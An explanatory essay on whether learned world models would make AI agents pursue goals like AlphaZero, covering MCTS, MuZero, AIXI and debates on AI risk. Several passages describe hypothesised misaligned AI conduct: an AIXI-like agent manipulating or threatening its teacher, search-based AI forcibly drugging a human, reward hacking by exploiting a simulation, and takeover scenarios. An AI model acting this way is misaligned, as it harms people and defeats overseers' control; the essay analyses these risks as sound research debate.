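# Would accurate learned world models make open-world AI agents pursue goals as AlphaZero does?

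## How AlphaZero uses its simulator

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced in December 2017. Given only the rules, it started from random play and learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

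AlphaZero is a reference point in arguments about advanced AI because it pursues one goal, winning, very effectively and without regard for anything else. AI agents that write software or run errands on the web do not obviously behave like that. One possible explanation is that they lack AlphaZero's perfect simulator of its world, which lets it try out moves before making them. Some people think this is the main difference, so an accurate learned model of the real world would remove it. Others answer that the world is too open and unpredictable for looking ahead to help as much, or that agents can pursue goals without a simulator. Judging between these views requires knowing what the simulator does in AlphaZero.

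### The basic terms

AlphaZero learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. A *state* is the situation at one moment. In chess, it includes the position on the board, whose turn it is, who may still castle and the counters used for draws. An *action* is a legal move. A *reward* is a number that follows an action. In chess, the only reward that matters to AlphaZero's training comes at the end of the game, and it is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A *policy* is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For example, "always capture if you can" is a policy. A *value function* estimates how much reward will follow from a given state, so +0.9 marks a position that nearly always wins and 0 marks a balanced one.

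A *simulator* is a program that takes a state and an action and returns what happens next. An *exact* simulator, such as the rules of chess written as code, is never wrong about the domain it covers. *Lookahead* means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of several candidates. A *rollout* is one imagined sequence of actions and predicted outcomes, and the *horizon* is how far ahead an agent plans or predicts.

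### The network and the search

Besides the simulator, AlphaZero has a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for every move (the policy) and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates the final result (the value function). The network could play on its own by always picking the move with the highest probability, but looking a few moves ahead often shows that this move is a mistake.

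The search, a method called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree with the current position at the root and moves as branches. For each move *a* from a position *s* it keeps three numbers:

- P(s,a), the probability that the network gave the move at first sight;
- N(s,a), how many rollouts have gone through the move so far;
- Q(s,a), the average value of the positions those rollouts reached.

Each rollout starts at the root and, at every position it passes, follows the move with the highest score under this rule:

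score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here "total visits" is the number of rollouts through all the moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rated highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. The rule comes from AlphaZero's predecessor, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017).

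At each step down the tree, the simulator takes the position and the chosen move and returns the next position. When the rollout reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. If the game is over there, the rules give the true result instead. In the *backup* that follows, the program carries the value back up the path, adds one to each N and recomputes each Q as the new average. It switches the value's sign at every other level because what is good for White is bad for Black.

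An example with invented numbers shows the whole cycle. It is AlphaZero's turn, and there are three candidate moves. Move A takes a pawn with the queen, and the network gives it a probability of 0.6. Move B is a quiet knight move with a probability of 0.3, and move C shuffles the king, with a probability of 0.1. The constant c is 1. Every score is zero before any visits, so we assume the first rollout goes to move A, which has the highest probability. All values are from AlphaZero's side.

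| Rollout | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value found | New average Q for that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A | +0.2 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.8 | −0.30 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.1 | +0.20 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | B | +0.3 | +0.23 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.22 | B | +0.1 | +0.20 |

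The second rollout goes a move deeper than the first, to a reply in which the opponent captures the queen, and the network values the resulting position at −0.8. The average for A drops to (0.2 − 0.8)/2 = −0.3. In the third rollout, A scores −0.3 + 0.6 × √2/3, or about −0.02, while B scores 0 + 0.3 × √2/1, or 0.42, so the search turns to B. C's score rises from 0.10 to 0.22 without any evidence in its favour, because the other moves keep collecting visits, so a longer search would eventually try C.

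After six rollouts, B has four visits, A has two and C has none. AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, so it plays B and keeps its queen. A real search is much longer. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017), the first account of AlphaZero, reports 800 rollouts per move during training.

Although its simulator is exact, AlphaZero still relies on a fallible predictor, the value function v, to choose moves. Nearly every rollout stops long before checkmate, and v then estimates how the rest of the game will go. This lets the search take the whole game into account, but it introduces some error. AlphaZero limits that error by averaging over many positions, so that mistakes in evaluation tend to cancel. Traditional chess programs instead assume best play by both sides and pass the single resulting value up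 to the root, and Silver and colleagues point out that this can carry the largest evaluation errors up with it.

### Training on the search's own results

The network begins with random weights, and its first policies and values are noise. The program plays both sides of a game and runs a full search before every move. During training it picks moves in proportion to their visits, with some random noise at the root, so that the games vary. When a game ends, the rules score it, and every position in it becomes a training example with two targets. The value v should match z, the actual result. The move probabilities p should match π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

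loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights.

In the example above, π is one third for A, two thirds for B and zero for C. Training would push the network's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 toward those figures, so in similar positions later it would give the knight move a higher probability before any search began. Silver and colleagues call the search in AlphaGo Zero a "policy improvement operator". The search turns the network's policy into a better one, the network learns to imitate it, and the next search starts from the improved policy.

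According to the 2017 paper, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training, or roughly 1,360 games a second. The training described in the *Science* version used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips only to generate games, and 16 newer ones to train the networks.

### Lookahead and practice

AlphaZero therefore uses the simulator for both lookahead and practice. When the program chooses a move, the simulator generates the positions in the search tree. For practice, it runs millions of complete games, restarts them freely and scores each one correctly. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes self-play data as theoretically unlimited, provided the program has a realistic environment to play in.

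AlphaZero uses its simulator both to play practice games and to look ahead, and during training it does the two together, searching before every practice move. In a tournament, a trained AlphaZero no longer practises but still searches. Researchers can also switch the search off and let the trained network play its first guess, as Silver and colleagues did with AlphaGo Zero. They measured strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The program rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating is well below the 3,739 of AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and slightly below the 3,144 of the version that beat the European champion in October 2015.

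So lookahead at the moment of play added over 2,000 points. Lookahead contributed more than that in total, because the raw network reached its 3,055 points by learning to imitate searches. But the raw network picks moves without lookahead and still plays Go at about the level of a program that beat a professional, which shows that training can store much of a search's benefit in a policy.

### MuZero: learning the model instead of coding it

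Nobody can write down the rules for most of the world, and reinforcement learning has two standard ways to deal with this. *Model-free* methods learn a policy or value function directly from experience, without predicting how the environment will behave. *Model-based* methods first learn a model of the environment and then plan with it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) presented DeepMind's MuZero, a model-based method that keeps AlphaZero's search but replaces the rules with a learned model.

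AlphaZero's search used the rules to compute the next position, list the legal moves, and recognize the end of a game. MuZero replaces all of these uses with a neural network in three parts. A representation function turns what the program has observed, such as the board or recent video frames, into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a proposed action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. The search then runs much as before, moving from one hidden state to the next. Illegal moves are not ruled out inside the tree, but the network learns to give them almost no probability because they never occur in the games it trains on.

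MuZero is unusual because of how its model is trained. The model starts from a position in a recorded game and runs forward five steps, using the actions the program took. At each step, the loss compares three predictions with the record: the predicted reward with the reward received, the predicted value with the return that followed, and the predicted policy with the search's recommendation. The only other term in the loss is a small penalty on large weights, as in AlphaZero. The hidden state therefore need not match the true state of the board or contain enough information to reconstruct it. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), a later account for general readers, explains that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops.

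MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a record on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games. DeepMind says that MuZero learns without being told the rules, which is true of its search but otherwise a little misleading. MuZero looks ahead with a learned model instead of the simulator, but it still uses the simulator for practice games. In chess, for example, the real rules determined which moves were legal at the root of each search and who won the game. The section on imperfect models covers how accurate MuZero's model remains under longer planning.

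A variant called MuZero Reanalyze needs less play in the real game. It spends 90% of its effort replanning episodes it has already played, using its current model to produce better training targets. This let it learn from 200 million frames per Atari game, which is still a lot of real play but a hundredth of the 20 billion frames that standard MuZero used.

### Value equivalence

The idea that a model need only be right about what matters for planning has a formal version. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defines two models as *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they yield the same Bellman updates. A Bellman update is one step of bookkeeping. It takes a state s, a policy and a provisional value function v, and returns

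the average of [ r + γ · v(s′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, and γ a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average runs over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. Two models that agree on this quantity may disagree about anything else.

A year later, in *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues used a looser condition, which requires the model to give every policy in the set the same long-run value as the real environment does. They prove that if this holds for all deterministic policies, a policy optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. Typically, many different models meet this condition. If part of the state never affects reward, such as the background of an image, the model can get that part completely wrong without making planning worse.

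A planner can therefore act optimally without a faithful model of the world, but that guarantee depends on which policies are in the set. Grimm and colleagues note that if the set leaves out a single deterministic policy, and that policy is the only optimal one, planning with the model may produce a worse policy. They also argue that MuZero's training loss controls the error for the policy that MuZero followed while gathering data, which is much weaker than being accurate for every policy. The equivalence also depends on the reward, so a new goal can require a new model. A model trained to predict who wins at chess, for example, may be useless for predicting how many pawns will be left.

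### World models and open-world agents

MuZero's dynamics function is a narrow example of a *world model*, a learned predictor of how an environment changes in response to actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, complains that the term is still loosely defined and has covered everything from video generators to systems that predict actions and observations together. Unlike a hand-written simulator, a world model is learned from data, so it can be right in some places and wrong in others.

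An *open-world agent* is an agent acting where the possible states, actions and other actors cannot be listed in advance. A world can be very large without being open. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the number of states as about 10⁴⁷ in chess and about 10⁷¹ in shogi, far too many to visit, yet the rules of each game determine every one of them. AlphaZero's network for chess has a fixed list of 4,672 conceivable moves, and there is always one opponent, who has the same list. An agent that runs a company's purchasing has no such list. Its suppliers can go bankrupt, change their prices or reply with a proposal nobody had thought of. Zhu observes that real environments may offer neither accurate simulators nor practice that takes few resources and can be reset. These two things correspond closely to AlphaZero's lookahead and practice, and a better world model might supply one without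 the other.

### Four parts of AlphaZero-like goal pursuit

"Pursuing goals as AlphaZero does" bundles together several properties that need not travel together. It helps to separate them:

1. A fixed objective. One measure of success applies throughout, and nothing the agent does alters it.
2. Choice by predicted consequences. The agent takes an action because of what it predicts the action will lead to.
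3. Superhuman strength. The agent achieves the objective more reliably than the best people can.
4. Indifference to whatever is not scored. Anything that has no bearing on the objective carries no weight in the choice.

The rules of chess include rules of movement, which determine how one position turns into another, and a scoring rule, which determines which final positions count as wins. The simulator is the rules of movement written as code. Because both kinds of rule come in the same rulebook, it is easy to credit the simulator with what the scoring rule contributes.

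AlphaZero chooses moves by using search to compare their predicted consequences. The search needs a simulator to make those predictions, whether it uses the rules for how pieces move or a learned substitute like MuZero's.

AlphaZero's strength also depends heavily on the simulator, through both lookahead and practice, but an exact simulator is not enough. Silver and colleagues report that Stockfish, which had the same perfect knowledge of the rules, examined 60 million positions a second to AlphaZero's 60,000 and lost the match. Shogi programs had always had exact rules, yet they had only recently begun to beat human champions when AlphaZero appeared. AlphaZero added a learned sense of which lines of play are worth examining. Practice in the simulator made that learning possible, but it also required the learning method and thousands of chips.

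The fixed objective comes from the scoring rule and from DeepMind's decision to train on it. AlphaGo Zero maximized its probability of winning, which suits Go. Chess has draws, so AlphaZero maximizes the expected result instead, and its designers had to choose what value to give a draw.

AlphaZero's indifference to everything but the result also comes from its objective. It sacrifices pieces for a long-term advantage because material matters only as a means to the result. In Go, a half-point win earns the same reward as a crushing one. A learned model can deepen this indifference, since a value-equivalent model may not represent what the reward leaves out, but the reward still determines what that is. If the scoring changed so that losing the queen subtracted half a point whatever the result of the game, the simulator would return the same positions and the search would work the same way,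 but after retraining AlphaZero would guard its queen with the same superhuman skill it now uses to pursue checkmate.

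## The case that a missing simulator is the main barrier

Some people think that AI agents do not pursue goals in the real world as AlphaZero pursues a win mainly because they have no simulator of it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Search over consequences finds strong actions, including ones that no human would have thought of.
2. A search can only be as good as the model it searches.
3. No adequate model of the real world has existed.
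4. Learned world models are closing that gap.

The conclusion is that an agent with an accurate enough world model could use search to plan in the real world, as AlphaZero does in chess, and would pursue its objective just as relentlessly. Hardly anyone makes the whole argument. Different writers defend different steps of it, often while arguing about something else.

*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, an essay from an AI safety forum, comes closest to the full argument. It imagines an AI that plans as AlphaGo does, with a network that suggests actions and a search that improves on them. If the AI's world model were a perfect simulation, the search would optimize the world itself, and a powerful enough search for ways to make paperclips would kill everyone and turn everything within reach into paperclips. If the model is imperfect, a deep search may instead find a plan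 that works only in the model. The essay compares this to two chess engines that each rate their own position as slightly better, because each steers toward the positions it overrates. Strong optimization of the world therefore requires "a robust and strong correlation between the world-model and reality".

### AIXI, the limiting case

The purest version of the idea is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, before AlphaZero existed. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from the fact that decision theory solves the problem of acting rationally when an agent knows the true probabilities of its environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write that with unlimited computing power, exhaustive search would solve chess and Go, but driving a car, predicting the stock market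 or babysitting your nephew would still seem difficult. Unlike chess and Go, these tasks don't come with known rules, so AIXI considers every possible set of rules at once.

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, and this continues until cycle m, the end of its life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line:

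aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- Each q is a computer program that might be the environment. Given AIXI's actions, it outputs observations and rewards. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The condition on q throws out every program that disagrees with what AIXI has seen so far.
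- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) halves a program's weight for every extra bit. This is AIXI's prior over all computable environments, and it favours simple ones.
- The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating max and Σ are the search. Each max picks the best action at that point, and each Σ averages over what the environment might send back. The search covers every sequence of actions that AIXI could take for the rest of its life.

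Suppose AIXI's experience has ruled out all but two programs and one cycle remains. Program X is 10 bits long and program Y is 12, so X has four times the weight of Y, which gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In X, pressing a lever earns 1 and pulling it earns nothing, while in Y, pressing earns nothing and pulling earns 3. The expected reward is 0.8 for pressing and 0.6 for pulling, so AIXI presses. If more cycles remained, a press that earned nothing would eliminate X, and AIXI would pull from then on.

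AlphaZero has one exact simulator, whereas AIXI starts with all possible simulators and discards those that the evidence contradicts. AIXI also searches exhaustively to the end, so it doesn't need a fallible value function like AlphaZero's. Its reward comes from outside, and its formula is the same whatever is rewarded. Hutter imagines putting AIXI in charge of a humanoid robot and raises the possibility that it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He leaves open whether such reward maximizers would be friendly or psychopathic.

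No computer can run AIXI. Applying the weights requires knowing which programs reproduce the agent's history, but some programs run forever without producing the next output, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. Hutter believed in 2012 that AIXI was *limit-computable*, meaning that some program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, even though nobody could tell when it had settled. Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit-computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, which is very hard to establish. A slightly different version of the agent that accepts actions within a small margin of the best is limit-computable.

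A result in the same paper fits the missing-simulator view well. An ordinary program can compute near-optimal actions and stop if the agent knows the true environment, but not if the environment is unknown. However, this only shows what is computable in principle, which includes solving chess by trying every game. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, points out that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every non-toy domain, including chess. Progress came from searching more efficiently, as AlphaZero does.

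Scaled-down versions of AIXI exist. Hutter describes one that combined a predictor from data compression with a tree search that had done well in computer Go. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that today's large language models may be approaching the predictor half of AIXI, because training a huge network to predict internet text is a limited form of the same inference. The AIXI recipe would then add explicit planning. They consider it an open question how closely current agents follow that recipe.

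### Search or imitation

AIXI searches by definition. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, argues that real AI will have to do something similar to become very capable. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) considers an AI that could found a company and run it for years, or invent a new scientific paradigm, without human help. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.) Random actions would almost never achieve such things, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones.

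Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the AI has goals and searches for actions that achieve them. Reinforcement learning and planning with a model both work this way. The other is imitation, in which the AI learns to predict what a skilled human would do and then does it.

Byrnes argues that search is ruthless by default because it looks for whatever maximizes the objective. Given the objective "It's good if the human is happy", it looks for whatever makes happiness most probable, which might be forcibly drugging the human. An imitator mostly copies people who are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes the abilities of large language models almost entirely to imitation, learned during *pretraining*, when they practise predicting human text. He concludes that if language models remain imitators, they will never get far beyond their training data,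 and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence through search. If somebody finds a way for language models to go further, he expects it to involve making them search, which will make them ruthless too.

A commenter asked why imitation could not go further by itself. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of subjective years, to see whether they build a new civilization's worth of science and technology, as humans did from nothing. The models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this has to depend on what the ideas achieve, since otherwise errors would pile up. The commenter replied that a good enough imitation of humans would include how humans invent things, and perhaps their social instincts. They also objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing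 share of how companies train language models.

That second objection looks stronger now than when Byrnes was writing in February 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof. The AI had no human refutation to copy, so either imitation can achieve more than Byrnes expected, or language models already use something besides imitation. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because it has a *checker*, a program that reliably determines whether a finished result is correct.

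Byrnes gives a serious argument that search finds strong actions and that search is linked to ruthlessness. The argument much less clearly supports the importance of a simulator, because Byrnes counts model-free reinforcement learning as consequentialism even though it never predicts how the environment will behave.

### What a wider model would change

A forum debate about whether reinforcement learning is inherently dangerous centred on why people don't fear MuZero, which plans with a learned model. A participant who writes as porby argued that the danger depends on how loosely training constrains what the system can learn. If a two-legged robot is rewarded only for climbing a mountain 15 kilometres away, and training somehow succeeds, it may have learned to exploit the physics simulation and launch itself across the map. If it is rewarded for every footstep, it will probably learn to walk.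 In porby's view, MuZero can discover superhuman chess, but the structure of the game and of its model prevents training from producing a general superintelligence fixated on making paperclips.

Byrnes asked whether this would still be true of a similar system that could learn a model of anything, including itself. porby replied that structure would still narrow the search, and that any practical system would remain very far from a "hypercomputer" (a close relative of AIXI) that tries every possible policy and keeps the best. But porby agreed that improved versions of MuZero in more general environments could do surprising things and would be more concerning. Byrnes added that a system can have enough structure to work and still find solutions its designers never imagined, as MuZero does in chess and human civilization did when it invented nuclear weapons. porby did not disagree, so both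 accept that MuZero's safety owes a lot to its narrow domain. They still differ on how quickly that safety would fade as the domain widened.

Participants in another discussion, under Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay on how soon powerful AI might arrive, tried to quantify the widening. EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, learns an Atari game to human level from two hours of play, or about a thousand seven-second clips. This takes one day on $10,000 worth of hardware. One participant imagined running it on a much larger scale in 2030. If hardware were 100 times cheaper and somebody spent $10 billion on it and ran it for 100 days, the system would have 10 billion times as much computation. A thousand examples of a 20,000-hour task would come to 20 million hours of experience, which is only 10 million times what EfficientZero needed. The remaining computation could go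 toward making the model a thousand times larger.

A sceptic had already objected that EfficientZero plans one time step at a time, whereas people plan at several levels at once. Going to the shop for cucumbers can be a single step in a person's plan, even though it takes millions of muscle movements. In reply to the calculation, the sceptic doubted that the right training data exists for the imagined system, which the sceptic called "EfficientZero-7". Blog posts, for example, are plentiful but leave out how the writers reached their conclusions. The sceptic was more open to the idea in fields where a slow but good simulator already exists, such as molecular design. There, a system could query the simulator, learn a faster copy of it and plan with the copy. The proposer then described a chatbot that first learns from logs of human conversations, then practises on hundreds of thousands of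 real people for several years, with their satisfaction as its reward. The proposer thought that this would kill everyone within a few years.

The calculation is crude, as its proposer said, because it assumes that a thousand examples will still be enough when each one lasts over two years instead of seven seconds. The examples would also be harder to collect. Atari games restart instantly, but without a simulator, an agent would have to carry out a thousand real two-year projects.

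The third exchange, about what happens when the world model is wrong, relates to *LOVE in a simbox* (2022), Jake Cannell's proposal to develop and test AI agents in simulated worlds. A defender of this approach described an agent with a world model, a planner and a hand-written objective, such as making diamonds. In a simulation, the defender said, the agent could learn the world perfectly, so its learned parts would cause no trouble. In the real world, the world model would be imperfect, the planner would run out of computing time, and the objective might be wrong. The defender claimed that the first two errors do not push the agent toward a different objective. A critic replied that small differences between the simulation and reality add up under strong optimization, and that nobody understands how a trained AI represents goals. The defender answered that humans also steer the future with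 imperfect models.

Errors in a bad model can do harm, though the defender may be right that they don't give the agent a new goal. A planner searches for the plans that score best, and some of those score well only because the model is wrong about them. This is *model exploitation*, the same effect as in the chess engines that both rate their own side as ahead.

### LeCun's blueprint

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, published a design for the kind of agent people imagine in these debates. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asks how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals, and how they could learn to reason and plan. His answer is an architecture with a world model at its centre.

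Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules. A configurator prepares the others for the task, and a perception module estimates the current state. The world model predicts future states, and a cost module scores how bad they are. An actor proposes actions, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. The cost module includes a critic that predicts future costs, so it does the job of AlphaZero's value function.

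Rose-Hulman (2024), a set of slides from an American engineering college, describes the planning loop. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the outcome, and the critic predicts its cost. The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost and carries out only its first action. The agent can also skip planning and go straight from perception to action, much as AlphaZero's network can play without search. One technical difference from AlphaZero is that LeCun's modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to an action would change the predicted cost and adjust the action accordingly, without having to try separate moves one by one.

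*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* describes a single world model that LeCun expects to cover text, images and video, short and long timescales, and every task. It would represent the world at several levels of abstraction, so the agent could use it for both long-term plans and split-second decisions. Such a model would answer the cucumber objection, and it is also the open-ended model that Byrnes asked porby about. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which had raised over a billion dollars by March 2026 to build world models of this general kind. So there is a funded plan to combine search with a broad world model, but that doesn't show that anyone can train a model accurate enough for the plan to work.

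### A "Move 37" for embodied agents

In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its 37th move at first looked like a mistake to commentators but turned out to be excellent. "Move 37" has become shorthand for a strong action that no human would have chosen. The team behind Genie 3 hopes to see similar actions from *embodied agents*, such as robots, which act through a physical or simulated body.

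Genie 3 is an *interactive video world model*, which generates video frame by frame in response to a user's or agent's actions. In *Genie 3*, Google DeepMind's announcement, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) present it as part of more than ten years' work on simulated environments for training agents. "We haven't really had a Move 37 moment for embodied agents yet," Jack Parker-Holder told reporters, referring to novel actions in the real world, according to *DeepMind thinks its new Genie 3 world model presents a stepping stone* (2025). TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* explains that nobody can collect enough real data to prepare a robot for every situation, but an agent with unlimited simulated worlds might find new solutions in them.

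The hope is that an agent can practice in generated worlds and then act in the real one, possibly without looking ahead. If this works, it will be good evidence that learned simulators can produce surprising strategies, but it will not show that an agent can plan a company's next year by searching a world model.

TechTalks also reports an objection from the host of the channel *AI Explained*, who asked how agents could ever be reliable if the worlds they train in get the physics wrong. The Genie team concedes that an agent that succeeds in a generated world may still behave incorrectly in the real one, but says that failure in the generated world can show that the agent is unreliable.

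### Who disputes which premise

Few people deny that search can find strong and unexpected actions, but the premise that a search is only as good as its model is more controversial. A commenter on *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* pointed out that companies have poor models of the world and still optimize. For example, they get better at avoiding tax by making predictions, trying things and learning from the results. This is a good objection to the claim that strong optimization needs an accurate model from the start, but a weaker one to the claim that a better model would help, since a company that could foresee the tax authority's response would need fewer attempts.

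The dispute is about whether an adequate model of the real world is possible. No one in these debates claims that one already exists. Genewein and colleagues call robust internal world models a key direction for research on agents, but they also think some systems will resist precise simulation, such as the weather, living organisms, economies and societies. In their view, even a superintelligence would have to run experiments on these in real time. If they are right, world models could improve a great deal and still leave out much of what a company or a government cares about.

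None of these writers says that the missing simulator is the only barrier, or even the main one. Genewein and colleagues list many other things that could slow progress toward superintelligence, including a shortage of training data, rising costs and the difficulty of evaluating superhuman work. They also note that current AI still has trouble with continual learning and robust planning. The paperclip scenario in the essay on optimization inside the mind assumes a powerful search and a lot of computing power as well as a perfect model.

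The strong form also assumes that an agent with an accurate model would be as indifferent as AlphaZero to everything outside its objective. Byrnes expects this indifference by default, but because of how search treats an objective, regardless of the model's quality. In AIXI the reward comes from the environment, and in LeCun's design the cost module is separate from the world model. A better model need not change either objective, just as it need not change AlphaZero's scoring rule.

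## The case that the world is too open for lookahead

The opposing view is that search finds strong actions when its predictions hold, but that predictions about the real world don't hold for long enough to make this matter much. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student there, set out a version of this view in detail in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They argue against the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems with long-term goals of their own overpower humanity. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they grant for the sake of argument that somebody might build an AI that plans years ahead. But they doubt that it would beat people who have AI systems of their own.

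### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman define an agent as having goal X if the simplest explanation of its past behaviour is that it was trying to achieve X. They call a goal short-term if it leads to something that people can judge on its merits, such as software or a bridge design. A goal is long-term if it needs planning on the scale of a world takeover, across many years and many other actors. Maximizing a company's market value over the next decade is an example, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Winning a game of chess is a short-term goal by this definition, so AlphaZero is a short-term AI.

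In their view, loss of control requires both a powerful AI with long-term goals and several key domains in which *only* AIs with long-term goals are powerful. Otherwise people could use AIs with short-term goals to write their software, defend their networks and check other AIs' work, and an AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people who had this help.

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways for a company to use AI. An *AI advisor* simulates the effects of a decision and explains its recommendation in terms that managers can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An *AI CEO* chooses a whole strategy, and its only justification may be a huge tree of moves and countermoves, like the one behind a queen sacrifice in chess. The strategy works only if the company keeps following it, so the board has to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence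 that such strategies would work in business, where one surprise can make a whole branch of the tree useless.

Another of their arguments seems to conflict with this one. They point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so even a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple verifier. If that were true of business strategy, a board could check the AI CEO's plan and would not have to trust it blindly. One commenter asked how long a human with an AI advisor would stay in charge before becoming the AI's "human peripheral". Another thought that human-led firms would keep an advantage because other people would trust them more.

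### Where prediction stops paying

The central claim is that predictive skill has diminishing returns as the forecast horizon grows. Barak and Edelman illustrate this with a sketch of two curves. The first is the uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, which rises with the horizon. The second is the skill needed to make the best possible forecast. It rises at first, because predicting next week takes more data and computation than predicting tomorrow. Beyond some horizon, however, the system becomes unpredictable, and the best available forecast is a simple rule of thumb that takes only modest skill.

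Weather forecasting fits the sketch, since heavy computation beats simpler methods over days and weeks but does little better than the historical average for the time of year further ahead. Barak and Edelman also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to spend their effort on moderately difficult questions and skip the easy and hopeless ones.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this misapplies chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, small errors grow until knowing the starting point no longer helps you predict what happens. The best forecast is then a fixed distribution, just as the best long-range weather forecast is the usual climate. But Kosoy pointed out that this result assumes a system confined to a bounded range. Wealth and technology have physical limits, but humanity is so far from them that both have kept growing, which leaves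 plenty of room for an AI to plan further ahead than people can.

Barak answered that a forecast has a predictable component and a chaotic one. The predictable component can keep growing, but a fairly simple baseline captures it best. The chaotic component amounts to noise in the long run. He argued that complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, so over long horizons the predictable component accounts for most of the achievable accuracy. Kosoy found this argument suspect without a more rigorous statement of it. She added that the world contains processes on many timescales, so a planner can begin with the slow ones and work back to what it should do today.

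Barak's answer works better for forecasting than for planning. A straight-line trend may be the best forecast of a country's output in 2040, but someone choosing between two policies needs to know which one would raise output above that trend. Kosoy's point is strongest for advantages that accumulate. Money earned last month can still be in the bank next year, when last month's rain will no longer affect the weather.

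AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) takes a position between the two. It describes a typical story about superintelligence, in which a boxed AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that ends in deadly nanofactories. It calls such stories ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on something no intelligence could predict. But it also disputes Barak and Edelman's sketch. Finding the best rules of thumb for a chaotic system can itself be hard, so the skill needed for the best possible performance need not fall, even though each extra bit of intelligence brings less benefit. AI Impacts concludes that chaos makes an AI's advantage smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

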